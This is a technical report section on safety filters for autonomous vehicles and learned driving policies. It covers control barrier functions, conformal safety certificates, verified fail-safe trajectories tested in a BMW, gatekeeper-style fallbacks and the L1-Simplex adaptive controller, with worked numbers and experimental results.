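To test the filter with a deliberately poor planner, Xu and colleagues stopped training a reinforcement learning policy before it could reliably avoid the road edges. They then ran it five times, for 30 seconds each, on each of four simulated maps: a small-scale test track, a German motorway interchange, a city intersection and an invented intersection with winding lanes. After every collision, the simulator put the car back on the road at a random position.

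Without the filter, the car hit the road edge an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times per run on the four maps. That makes 364 collisions in ten minutes of driving, or one every 1.6 seconds. With the filter, there were none. The computation for each 50 ms time step took less than 25 ms on a laptop processor, and running the policy took less than 1 ms of that.

In the simulation, the filter had correct information about the road edges, the car's state and the car's response to every command. The edges did not move, and there was no other traffic. Under these conditions the filter should succeed as long as its program has a solution, and the generous limits on the commands made a solution easy to find. The simulated cars were 16 cm long and could accelerate or brake at 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity. Their steering could turn at 40 rad/s, fast enough to swing the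 wheels from one extreme to the other within one time step.

On a full-size car, the same settings could require an acceleration the car can't produce. A car 0.6 m from the edge and closing at 1.2 m/s just meets the condition. If the road then narrows by 0.1 m, the car needs a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² to meet it again, twice what the grip assumed in the earlier cornering example allows. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that abrupt narrowings and sudden detours may leave the program without a solution.

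### When no permitted command satisfies the condition

The problem is easier to see with braking. Suppose a car approaches a barrier across a closed ramp at 20 m/s. The time step is 0.1 s, and the condition lets the distance to the barrier shrink by at most a tenth per step. The car covers 2 m per step, so the filter doesn't require any braking until the barrier is 20 m away. But stopping at 5 m/s² takes 40 m, so by then the car can't stop in time, and the filter runs out of commands that satisfy the condition.

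Control engineers therefore distinguish a candidate barrier function, which only marks where the car is safe now, from a valid one, for which some permitted command always satisfies the condition. Distance from an obstacle is usually only a candidate. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, turn it into a valid one by measuring it further ahead. Their filter simulates the car braking to a standstill along its route and takes the smallest margin $B$ on the way. It then requires

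$$B_{k+1}\ge(1-\lambda)B_k,$$

where $k$ counts the time steps and $\lambda$ is the largest fraction of the margin that the car may lose per step.

At 60 m from the ramp barrier, the car would stop with 20 m to spare, so $B$ is 20 m. If the car keeps its speed, $B$ falls by 2 m in the next step, exactly the tenth that the condition allows. The filter therefore begins to slow the car at 60 m instead of 20 m. It always has an allowed action, because full braking satisfies the condition at every step if $B$ was non-negative at the start. This gives recursive feasibility without the separately computed terminal set of tube MPC. Later systems use stored braking manoeuvres in a similar way.

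The tests used maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection, with 12 to 16 simulated cars controlled by deliberately unsafe learned policies. This time the cars had realistic limits of 6 m/s² on braking and 1 rad/s on steering. Each filter was tested in 60 one-minute runs. In the table, a run loses the guarantee if full braking would have broken a safety margin at some moment.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to full braking per 1,000 steps |
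|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – |
| One step ahead, same geometry | 0.61 | 60 | – |
| One step ahead, best published version | 0.25 | 60 | – |
| Braking margin over a fixed period | 0 | 14 | 3.3 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
| Braking margin until standstill | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

Every collision with a one-step filter followed a step in which the program had no solution. A version that looked ahead to standstill but rounded off the cars' corners also had no collisions, although it braked fully about twice as often, so crude geometry did not cause the collisions. Model predictive shielding, which simulates the same braking manoeuvre, was equally safe but much rougher, because it replaces a rejected command with full braking instead of searching for the nearest acceptable command, as the barrier filter does.

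The guarantee assumes that the cars move exactly as the model predicts and that all of them run the filter and broadcast their positions and routes. A comparison with recorded human drivers at the roundabout shows how heavily the filtered policies rely on other cars cooperating. With the same traffic, the policies cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds without a collision, mostly by entering gaps that people would not take. The policies had an even chance of going first when a circulating car was 1.39 seconds away, while human drivers needed a gap of 3.89 seconds for the same chance. In one case the circulating car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. The manoeuvre was safe because that car was certain to cooperate, whereas a human driver looking the other way might not have braked.

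### Training with the barrier condition

A filter prevents the crash but does not improve the planner. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) therefore use the barrier condition during training. They insert the policy's command into the condition and, if the result is negative, convert the shortfall to a penalty between 0 and −1. Computing the penalty requires no optimisation, and the policy drives without a filter after training.

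This kind of penalty differs from BC-SAC's off-road term, which depends only on distance. That term gives −0.7 per step to a car driving parallel to the road edge, 0.3 m inside it. The barrier condition gives the same car no penalty, because the gap isn't shrinking. In a simulated intersection, Xu and Alrifaee found that their reward gave better overall performance than rewards based on distance or time to collision and was less sensitive to tuning.

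The later work with Sayed is less favourable to the one-step version. On the map used for training, policies trained with it collided 0.71 times per kilometre, compared with 0.86 for a time-to-collision reward. On an unfamiliar map, they collided more often than the time-to-collision policies, at 1.61 times per kilometre against 1.27. A reward based on the braking margin lowered the rates to 0.05 on the training map and 0.59 on the unfamiliar one, so most of the benefit came from looking further ahead. Even with that reward, policies collided much more often on the unfamiliar map.

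Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee also trained policies with the filter switched on, so that no collisions happened during training. Because a policy trained this way may learn to depend on its safety layer, they deducted reward in proportion to how much the filter changed each command. After this training, the policies' collision rate with the filter off fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. With the filter on, it changed 6.1% of their commands instead of 13.7%. More cars per minute reached their destinations than before, so the policies had not simply learned to stand still.

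### When the road edge is uncertain

All of these filters calculate $h$ from a road edge that they treat as exact, but cameras and laser scanners misplace the edge. If the error never exceeds 0.2 m, the filter can keep its guarantee by subtracting 0.2 m from $h$. The car in the first example then counts as 0.3 m from the edge and may approach it at no more than 0.3 m/s. But if perception software fails to recognise the cones across a closed ramp, the edge is wrong by the width of the ramp, which is too much for any usable margin to cover.

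In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) accept that a filter's assumptions will sometimes be wrong and that the car often cannot detect when, so they make the filter more cautious whenever the learned policy is in unfamiliar surroundings. To measure familiarity, they use a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses and then reconstructs the laser scans. Its reconstructions are less accurate for scans unlike those in the policy's training data, so a large error means low confidence. The filter lets the safety margin shrink by up to 55% per step at full confidence, but by only 8% at zero confidence. Any limit in this range is safe while the filter's assumptions hold.

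They tested the idea on simulated F1TENTH cars. The policy had trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, but the test tracks had sharp corners in both directions. In half of the tests, they lowered the friction coefficient from 1.05 to 0.6 without giving the filter the new value. Each entry covers 60 laps.

| Filter setting | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
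|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Always cautious (8%) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive (55%) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adjustable filter was as safe as the cautious one and slightly faster, by only 0.5 seconds per lap at low grip. Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary. The success was also partly luck, because the autoencoder cannot measure friction. Its confidence dropped because the sharp corners looked unfamiliar, and these happened to be where the low grip mattered. On a wet corner that looked familiar, the filter would have stayed permissive. A misplaced road edge poses the same risk if the faulty scan looks like an ordinary road, but the experiment did not include one.

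### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method. Engineers record how wrong a predictor was in many past cases and subtract a correction large enough to have covered the error in most of them. The method works with any predictor, although a poor one needs a larger correction.

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, certify the clearance between a car and other road users along a planned trajectory. In 150 of 300 recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, they compared the clearance predicted for the planner's chosen four-second trajectory with the clearance calculated from where everyone actually went. For a target of 90%, they subtract the 136th smallest of the 150 overestimates, 1.43 m, from the predicted clearance. A trajectory with a predicted clearance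 of 2 m therefore gets a certified clearance of 0.57 m.

In the other 150 drives, the actual clearance was at least as large as the certified clearance 93.3% of the time. But the correction was so large that only 68.7% of trajectories had a certified clearance of zero or more. Averaging the worst 10% of several predicted futures, instead of relying on one, cut the correction to 0.03 m and raised that share to 87.3%.

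The 90% is an average over all drives. If closed ramps appear in 1% of drives, the certificate could be wrong every time and still meet its target. It also isn't a statement about the trajectories that pass. If the method certified only 20% of trajectories, half of those certificates could be wrong without exceeding the permitted 10% of all drives. (A wrong certificate means less clearance than stated, which need not be a collision.)

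The guarantee also requires new drives to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means they come from the same mix of places and situations. When calibrated separately for each city, the single-prediction method needed a correction of 0.15 m in Pittsburgh and 2.70 m in Singapore. The Pittsburgh correction could therefore be far too small in Singapore, and rare scenarios pose the same problem in a more extreme form.

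A stricter target would need many more recorded drives. With $n$ drives, the method gives a finite correction only for error rates of at least $1/(n+1)$. This limit is about 0.7% for 150 drives, and an error rate of one in a million would need 999,999 drives.

Using the certificate to choose a different trajectory changes the situations the car meets next, so the original calibration no longer covers the whole drive. Chang and Ahmed tried a simpler, uncalibrated version of their check in closed-loop simulation and claim no guarantee for it. Across 50 scenarios, the average minimum clearance rose from 1.223 to 1.238 m, which is within statistical noise.

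We could apply the same calculation to road edges by comparing perceived edges with surveyed ones. This would replace the guessed 0.2 m with a measured correction, but the guarantee would have the same limits.

### Learned barrier functions

Sometimes engineers cannot write down $h$, for example when the filter receives only camera images. They can instead train a network to estimate how safe the car would remain if the best available avoidance policy took over, and use its output as the barrier function. Nothing guarantees that this estimate is right, and it is most likely to be wrong where training data are scarce. The filter can therefore fail in the same rare scenarios as the planner it supervises.

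Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, correct such a network while the car drives. Consecutive moments of a drive are not exchangeable, so they use an adaptive version of conformal prediction. After each step, the filter checks whether the network overestimated the car's safety by more than the current allowance, and updates

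$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\eta\,(a-e_t).$$

Here $a$ is the target error rate, $a_t$ the rate the filter currently uses, and $\eta$ the size of the adjustment. The error $e_t$ is 1 if the overestimate was too large and 0 otherwise. With a target of 20% and $\eta$ = 0.05, an error lowers $a_t$ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious. Each correct step raises $a_t$ by 0.01, so four correct steps offset one error.

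In a simulated driving task with camera images, a car with a fixed threshold spent 140 of 1,000 steps in states that the network rated unsafe. The adaptive filter reduced this to 36 with a 20% target and to 20 with a 10% target. With either filter, the car reached only about one goal per run instead of six. The unsafe-step counts rely on the network's own ratings, so a step with a low rating counts as unsafe whether or not the car hit anything.

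Huriot and colleagues describe their result as a soft guarantee because it limits only the long-run share of errors. If the filter starts at the 20% target, the theorem guarantees an error rate within 1.7 percentage points of that target over 1,000 steps. Over 20 steps, the permitted deviation is 85 points, so the theorem does not limit the errors. At 20 steps per second, those 20 steps last one second, about as long as the car may have to react to a sudden cut-in. The update rule can respond within that second, because five errors in a row bring $a_t$ from 20% to zero. The filter then switches to the learned avoidance policy, which the method does not certify as safe.

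## Verified fail-safe trajectories: the BMW test-vehicle experiments

A fallback protects better if it is verified before the car needs it. The safety layer in Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* lets the car follow the planner's trajectory only while a verified fail-safe trajectory branches off it. The fail-safe trajectory avoids every position that other road users could legally reach and ends in a state where the car can remain safe. Pek and Althoff tested the method in a BMW 7-series, with support from BMW. Althoff and Dolan had already tested an earlier verification method in a car at Carnegie Mellon University, which they described in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014).

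### One verification cycle

The safety layer begins each cycle with set-based prediction. For each road user and each moment, it computes a region that contains every position the road user could legally reach. Planners usually assume only that other road users will do the most likely thing, for example that the car ahead will keep its speed. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes how software computes everywhere a vehicle could physically get to, then removes the positions it could reach only by breaking a traffic rule, such as overtaking past a no-passing sign.

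These regions grow quickly. A pedestrian walking at up to 2 m/s, the limit in the BMW tests, could be anywhere within 2 m of their starting point after one second and within 10 m after five. A plan covering several seconds will therefore often cross one of the regions, even if a collision is very unlikely.

The layer deals with this by keeping the safe part of the plan. It finds the time-to-react, the last moment along the plan at which the car can still escape, and computes a fail-safe trajectory from that point. If it finds one, the car follows the plan up to that point, with the fail-safe trajectory as a backup. Usually the next cycle supplies a new verified plan before the car gets there, so the car never drives the fail-safe trajectory. If the layer can't verify the new plan, the car stays on the last verified trajectory and drives its fail-safe part if no later plan passes in time.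 It returns to normal driving as soon as a new plan passes the check.

### How much free road a plan needs

Suppose the car drives at 15 m/s and its brakes take 0.3 s to respond, then slow it at 6 m/s². It travels 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 m before the brakes act and 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m while braking, so it needs 23.25 m to stop. A plan to continue at 15 m/s is acceptable only while at least that much road ahead stays free. With a stationary lorry 60 m ahead, the car can follow the plan for another (60 − 23.25)/15 = 2.45 s before it has to start the fail-safe trajectory. The BMW tests limited braking to 4 m/s², which raises the stopping distance to 32.6 m, and a slippery road would raise it further.

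The car needs less room behind a moving vehicle, because that vehicle also needs some distance to stop. If the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car, the required gap is

$$\Delta=\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_b^2}{2a_b}+v\,\delta,$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ its braking and $\delta$ its delay, and $v_b$ and $a_b$ are the speed and braking of the vehicle ahead. The tests assumed that other vehicles accelerate at no more than 5 m/s². If this limit also applies to braking, two cars at 15 m/s need a gap of 28.1 − 22.5 + 4.5 = 10.1 m. But if the car in front makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², the gap has to be 18.6 m. Such a stop breaks no traffic rule, so the guarantee depends on correct physical limits as well as on legal behaviour.

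The car can also escape by swerving into a neighbouring lane. Pek and Althoff calculate the time this takes as $\sqrt{2d/a_y}+\delta$, where $d$ is the sideways distance and $a_y$ the largest sideways acceleration. With the test values $d = 3.5$ m, $a_y = 8$ m/s² and $\delta = 0.3$ s, the manoeuvre takes 1.24 s. At 15 m/s, the car could start to swerve 18.5 m before a stationary obstacle, much later than it would have to brake. The formula covers only the time to reach the lane, so the layer must still compute a complete trajectory that also straightens the car.

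### Where the escape has to end

A safe manoeuvre must avoid collisions and leave the car able to avoid them afterwards. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, simulated a car that could choose between two overtaking manoeuvres, both collision-free for the 3.5 s they covered. One ended at 10.3 m/s, slow enough for the car to stop behind the next vehicle. The other ended 2.7 m further on at 11.1 m/s, and a crash was then unavoidable.

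A fail-safe trajectory must therefore end in an invariably safe set, which serves the same purpose as the terminal set in predictive control. The layer builds this set from the braking and swerving distances above. In the overtaking scenario, the computation took less than 0.3 ms. Pek compared the result with an outer limit on the true safe set and found a gap of at most 3.1 m, less than a car's length. The simple distance formulas excluded little of the true safe set in this case, so most of the method's conservatism probably comes from the predictions.

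### The induction, and where "legally" enters

The safety proof starts with the car at a standstill. The car may move off only after the layer has verified a first plan, so it begins on a verified trajectory. In each later cycle, the car switches to the next plan if that plan passes verification. Otherwise, it stays on the old trajectory, which avoids all predicted regions and ends in a safe state. Either way, the car is on a verified trajectory in the next cycle, where the same argument applies.

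The second case works only if the old escape is still free. It is guaranteed to be free as long as other road users stay within the regions predicted for them a cycle earlier, which they do if they obey traffic rules and physical limits. A driver who runs a red light may be somewhere the prediction had ruled out, and then the proof no longer covers the old escape. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting property legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within traffic rules.

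Traffic rules require following vehicles to keep their distance, so the layer doesn't check for collisions with them when the car brakes in its own lane. A fail-safe stop can therefore end in a rear-end collision without contradicting the proof.

The proof also requires the car to follow the fail-safe trajectory accurately. Pek and Althoff suggest enlarging the obstacles by the largest tracking error, which has the same effect as a tube around the trajectory, but they leave this step out of their study.

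### Finding an escape in milliseconds

Pek and Althoff generate fail-safe trajectories by optimisation rather than machine learning, because this part of the software must always meet its deadline and engineers must be able to audit it. The layer plans the speed along the lane first, then the sideways motion. Each step is a convex problem, so the solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best.

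The layer brakes by default and swerves only if braking alone would not prevent a collision. Braking and swerving use the same tyre grip, so the layer first reserves the grip needed for the swerve. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² of acceleration in total and the swerve takes 6, then √(8² − 6²) ≈ 5.3 m/s² remains for braking.

Planning speed and steering separately can miss an escape maneuver that requires close coordination between them. The car then follows the previous one, so the result is needless braking rather than a crash.

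### 127 drives in a BMW

The planner in these experiments was not learned. For the first type of test, Pek and Althoff wrote a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds and swung from side to side at random. They describe one drive of each type in detail:

| Hazard | Speed before the escape | Escape | Time for verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam car standing in the lane | About 10 m/s | Braked to a standstill | 13 ms |
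| Simulated car cut in and braked hard | 12.5 m/s | Swerved onto the shoulder | 26 ms |
| Foam pedestrian with simulated movement entered the lane | 12.2 m/s | Swerved into the left lane, then stopped | 23 ms |

The car avoided a collision in all 127 drives. The highest sideways acceleration was 4.8 m/s², well below the assumed limit of 8 m/s². In the pedestrian test, however, Pek and Althoff timed the pedestrian's entry into the lane so that the car could no longer stop but could still swerve. If the pedestrian had stepped out later, the car might not have been able to avoid a collision.

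A random planner is a hard test of whether the layer can work with any plan, but it provides little evidence about how often the layer would interrupt a learned planner, which usually drives sensibly and fails in particular situations.

Pek's thesis includes a learned agent, but only in simulation. The agent chose between keeping its lane and changing to the left or right on a three-lane motorway. Its reward depended only on how close its speed stayed to a target, with no penalty for crashing. The safe sets determined which of the three actions it could choose, a form of the masking that Krasowski and colleagues tested.

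More recent systems apply set-based prediction to other decision-makers. *SanDRA* (2025) uses it to check driving decisions made by a large language model, and its guarantee again covers only behaviour consistent with the assumed traffic rules. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each behaviour component must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its plan, so a learned planner would have to produce its own, whereas Pek and Althoff's layer computes one for it.

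### What the layer would have done on a commute

To estimate how often the layer would intervene in normal traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives on a 17 km route between two BMW sites near Munich in March 2019. A person drove, and the software later checked whether it could verify the driver's inputs. On average, prediction took 20.1 ms and planning 16.1 ms.

On the drive with the most rejections, the layer failed to verify 101 of 6,157 inputs. That is 1.64%, or about 23 seconds of a 23-minute drive. Pek and Althoff examined each case:

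| Reason for the rejection | Cases | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | Needless |
| Solver found no escape although one existed | 14 | Needless |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | Needless |

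The layer had no right-of-way rules, so it predicted that oncoming cars would turn across the driver's path. These predictions caused the largest group of needless rejections, which a better rule set could remove. The 18 cases of high uncertainty are harder to classify because rejecting those inputs was correct given the information available to the software, but some of the rejections would have felt to a passenger like braking for no reason.

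The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%. Because the layer never controlled the car on this route, the recordings can't show how drivers behind it would have reacted.

### Caution in city traffic

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues replayed critical city situations recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner unaware of other road users. But John McDermid of the University of York, commenting independently for the Science Media Centre, pointed out that in one scenario the car would have been on a fail-safe path more than half the time. He warned that frequent slowing and stopping could make it a nuisance to others and potentially unsafe. This doesn't conflict with the Munich figure of 1.64%, because that figure comes from an attentive human driver on a route with mostly clear priority.

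Benjamin Heydecker of University College London gave the example of a car that steers around a pedestrian on the pavement in case they step into the road. By the earlier figures, stopping from 15 m/s takes 2.8 s, and a pedestrian walking at 2 m/s can cover 5.6 m in that time. If the prediction lets pedestrians enter the road anywhere, a person standing several metres from the lane can therefore block the fail-safe trajectory. Heydecker thought the method would be most practical in plazas with slow traffic and on roads reserved for autonomous vehicles.

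### Road users who break the rules

A dependable safety check has to assume some limits on other people's behaviour. If it allowed for everything physically possible, including illegal behaviour, then every driver in dense traffic might be trying to hit the car, and no plan would be safe. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) estimates that a car in such traffic would have a collision every few seconds. The rules of the road are a natural choice of limits because courts use them to assign blame.

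A car can injure someone without being to blame. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex objected that the car could hit someone whose illegal but predictable behaviour a different system would have anticipated. Pek and Althoff partly address this by adapting the prediction when the system observes a particular road user breaking a rule. The cut-in test shows that the layer can also find a new escape after another driver's dangerous manoeuvre, but such an escape is not guaranteed to exist.

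Pek and Althoff criticise responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, because it assumes that other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not. Their own proof has a similar weakness because it also relies on assumptions about other road users, but it states them formally, so an authority could inspect and change them.

Obeying traffic rules can also rule out an evasive maneuver. In one of Pek's simulations, a slower car cut in 15 m ahead of the autonomous car, which was driving at 20 m/s, and then braked hard. The autonomous car had 0.15 s to react before it had to swerve left. When a stationary obstacle blocked the left lane, it could avoid a collision only by using the shoulder. Pek recommends that legislators let autonomous vehicles use the shoulder in such emergencies.

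### A standstill is not always safe

Most fail-safe trajectories end with the car stationary. Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University objected to the assumption that stationary cars are safe, because they often aren't on a UK motorway. A car that stops in a live lane can meet the proof's conditions, because the traffic behind has a legal duty to avoid it, but its passengers are still in danger.

Designers can require the escape to end in a suitable place, such as the dedicated standstill areas that Pek and Althoff mention. This makes escapes harder to find. A car in the middle lane would have to cross another lane to reach the shoulder, and the region a single vehicle in that lane is predicted to occupy could block its path. The safety layer would then reject more plans, or allow the car into the middle lane only when the path to the shoulder is clear.

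### Three ways to use a fallback

Pek and Althoff's layer computes a new fail-safe trajectory in every cycle. A simpler layer uses one fixed fallback, such as changing to the emergency lane, and simulates where it would take the car. Kim and colleagues compare three filters of this type, and their highway results are given earlier in this report.

A backup barrier function works like the braking-margin filter of Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, but with any fallback manoeuvre. It adjusts the planner's command and doesn't switch to the fallback. Model predictive shielding does switch, and it tests only one more step of the plan. Gatekeeper tests many switching times and picks the latest safe one:

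$$T^*=\max\{\,T\in[0,T_H]:\ \text{plan for } T,\ \text{then fallback, is safe}\,\}.$$

The filter searches up to $T_H$ ahead, and the planner keeps control if $T^*$ is above zero. Gatekeeper accepts every command that shielding accepts, because the times it tests include one step. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for backup barrier functions, except at the boundary of the set of states where the barrier filter does not change the command.

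Suppose the fallback is to pull onto the shoulder, but a parked van blocks the shoulder beside the car. Shielding's check fails because pulling over after one more step would hit the van. Gatekeeper can let the car drive past if the lane is free and the shoulder beyond the van is clear.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket where it could hide. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The table gives averages over five trials.

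| Filter | Planner in control | Reached the goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 ms |

The robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached with the first two filters, but with gatekeeper it retreated once and then set off for the goal. Testing the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time to 1.3 ms.

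Gatekeeper's switching time resembles Pek and Althoff's time-to-react, since both delay the fallback as long as possible. The advantage may be smaller in real traffic. Gatekeeper searched 10 s ahead in the hallway, where the obstacle moved at a steady 3 m/s. Set-based predictions of cars and pedestrians would cover much of the road after 10 s, so a late switch would often fail the check. A poor fallback or an inaccurate vehicle model also limits all three filters.

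### How late is too late?

Delaying an intervention leaves the planner in control for longer, but a filter can intervene only when it runs. Suppose a filter runs every 0.05 s and intervenes once the free road ahead is down to the car's stopping distance of 23.25 m. With 23.5 m left, it does not intervene. By the time it runs again, the car has travelled 0.75 m and can no longer stop in time.

*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) addresses this problem for filters that precompute all states from which a crash is unavoidable. Engineers often add a safety margin by trial and error. Borquez instead calculates which states could lead into this unsafe set within one control interval, under the worst command and disturbance, and activates the filter there. In the example, the worst command might be to accelerate at 2 m/s². The car would then be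 faster at the next check and need 23.5 m to stop, so the filter has to act at about 24.3 m.

Borquez tested the method on a simulated robot that drove at 0.3 m/s among four obstacles, with a planner that ignored them. He ran 100 trials for each of four control intervals between 0.1 and 0.4 s. With the original boundary, 5 to 11 trials per interval were free of collisions. The expanded boundary raised this to between 67 and 86.

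Failures remained even though the filter had the robot's exact position and an exact model of its motion. The paper's safety proof assumes that the avoidance controller can keep the robot safe once it takes over. That holds if the controller can change its command at any instant, but the simulated controller had to hold each command for a whole interval. Borquez acknowledges that the method therefore provides no guarantee.

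The success rate was highest at the longest interval, which seems backwards. Borquez's likely explanation is that the expanded boundary assumes a planner that steers straight for the obstacle. The real planner didn't, so the longer interval gave the filter more spare room.

Pek and Althoff's layer avoids the late-activation problem because it verifies the next part of the planned trajectory before the car drives it. If a computation finishes late, the car can still follow the fail-safe trajectory that was verified previously.

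## When the vehicle model is wrong: the L1-Simplex controller

A fail-safe trajectory works only if the car can brake and steer as hard as the safety layer assumed when it verified the trajectory. On a flat road, tyres with a friction coefficient $\mu$ can slow a car by at most $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². The shortest distance in which the car can stop from speed $v$ is therefore

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

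*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) gives typical friction coefficients of 0.7 to 0.9 for dry roads, 0.4 to 0.7 for wet roads and 0.2 to 0.4 for icy ones. A car at 15 m/s can stop in about 14 m with a coefficient of 0.8, but needs 38 m with a coefficient of 0.3. If friction falls to 0.3 and the safety layer still uses 0.8, it would accept a plan with an obstacle 15 m ahead, and the car would hit the obstacle at almost 12 m/s with the brakes fully on.

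The planner and the safety layer can therefore fail together on ice. The planner was trained on few icy roads and may brake too late, and the layer that should correct this mistake underestimates the stopping distance. With a fixed disturbance bound that covers ice, the car would have to keep 38 m free on dry roads too. The alternative is to detect while driving that the model is wrong, and then compensate for the error, learn a new model, or do both, as *SL1-Simplex* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2020) does.

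### A complex controller with a simple backup

L1-Simplex extends the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems without shutting those systems down. A high-performance controller, which can be a neural network, normally drives. The backup is a high-assurance controller that is simple enough to verify. A monitor switches to the backup when the system nears the edge of a safety envelope, a set of states from which the backup can recover.

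To find such an envelope, engineers look for a matrix $P$ such that $e^\top Pe$ keeps falling while the high-assurance controller drives. Here $e$ is the difference between the car's actual and intended state. If $e^\top Pe$ starts below 1, it stays below 1, so the states where $e^\top Pe < 1$ form an invariant set. Mao and colleagues switch at a value $\theta$ below 1 to leave room for disturbances.

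During driving, the monitor only evaluates this expression, whereas model predictive shielding simulates the fallback in every cycle. But engineers compute $P$ from a vehicle model, and a small envelope forces the monitor to switch early. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) enlarge the usable region by switching among several high-assurance controllers and constructing the safe region at run time. Their system kept mobile robots safe under injected faults and also protected a controller trained by behaviour cloning.

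The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the high-performance controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does this once the system is safe and stable. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design a new switching rule for each application. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still bases run-time safety on Simplex, because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

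### Estimating a disturbance and cancelling it

The original Simplex architecture protects against faulty control software, but its backup still needs an accurate vehicle model. Mao and colleagues therefore use L1 adaptive control for the backup. In simplified form, it consists of

$$\dot{\hat x}=Ax+Bu+\hat f-\alpha(\hat x-x),\qquad \dot{\hat f}=-K(\hat x-x),\qquad u=\bar u-C\hat f.$$

The first equation predicts the car's state $\hat x$ from the model, the command $u$ and the estimated disturbance $\hat f$. The second corrects the estimate whenever the prediction differs from the measured state $x$, and a larger gain $K$ makes the correction faster. The third subtracts the estimate from the normal command $\bar u$ after passing it through a low-pass filter $C$, which removes rapid changes. (A further rule, left out here, keeps the estimate within an assumed bound.)

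Suppose the controller commands 3 m/s² of braking on a hill that pulls the car forward by 1 m/s². The car decelerates at only 2 m/s², so it travels faster than predicted. The estimate of the hill's pull grows until it reaches 1 m/s², and the controller then commands 4 m/s² to achieve the intended 3.

A simple filter with a bandwidth of 10 radians per second lets through 63% of a sudden correction after 0.1 s and 95% after 0.3 s. If the estimate is immediate, the hill adds only 0.1 m/s to the car's speed before the correction takes full effect. The controller can't cancel a disturbance that changes much faster than the filter responds. Designers accept this limit because, as *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) explains, noise in the fast estimate would otherwise reach the actuators and could destabilise the system.

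The name refers to the L1 norm, which is $\int_0^\infty|g(t)|\,dt$ for a system with impulse response $g(t)$. For one disturbance and one error, this is the peak-to-peak gain, which the SZTAKI papers do not calculate for their H-infinity controllers. L1 control therefore bounds the largest error rather than the error's energy. An error in speed can increase the disturbance that caused it, so the bound holds only if the part of the disturbance that the filter doesn't cancel stays small enough to keep the two from amplifying each other.

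Adaptive control can't create grip, however. If the hill is icy and the tyres can supply only 2.9 m/s², a command of 4 m/s² locks the wheels. Mao and colleagues therefore limit wheel slip, which they define as

$$s=|v-r\omega|,$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $r$ the wheel radius and $\omega$ the wheel's rate of rotation. A car at 10 m/s whose wheels turn at a speed equivalent to 8 m/s has a slip of 2 m/s. The safety envelope keeps slip below a boundary set for each road surface, so the controller combines speed regulation with the work of anti-lock brakes and traction control.

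### When to switch and when to relearn

The high-assurance controller takes over in either of two cases. One is that the estimated disturbance exceeds the largest value that normal conditions could produce. The other is that the car reaches the edge of the envelope and is still moving outwards:

$$e^\top Pe=\theta\quad\text{and}\quad e^\top P\dot e>0.$$

The envelope test is necessary because a dangerous command that the car executes correctly does not appear as a disturbance. The system waits a minimum time between switches because rapid switching between two stable controllers can make a car unstable.

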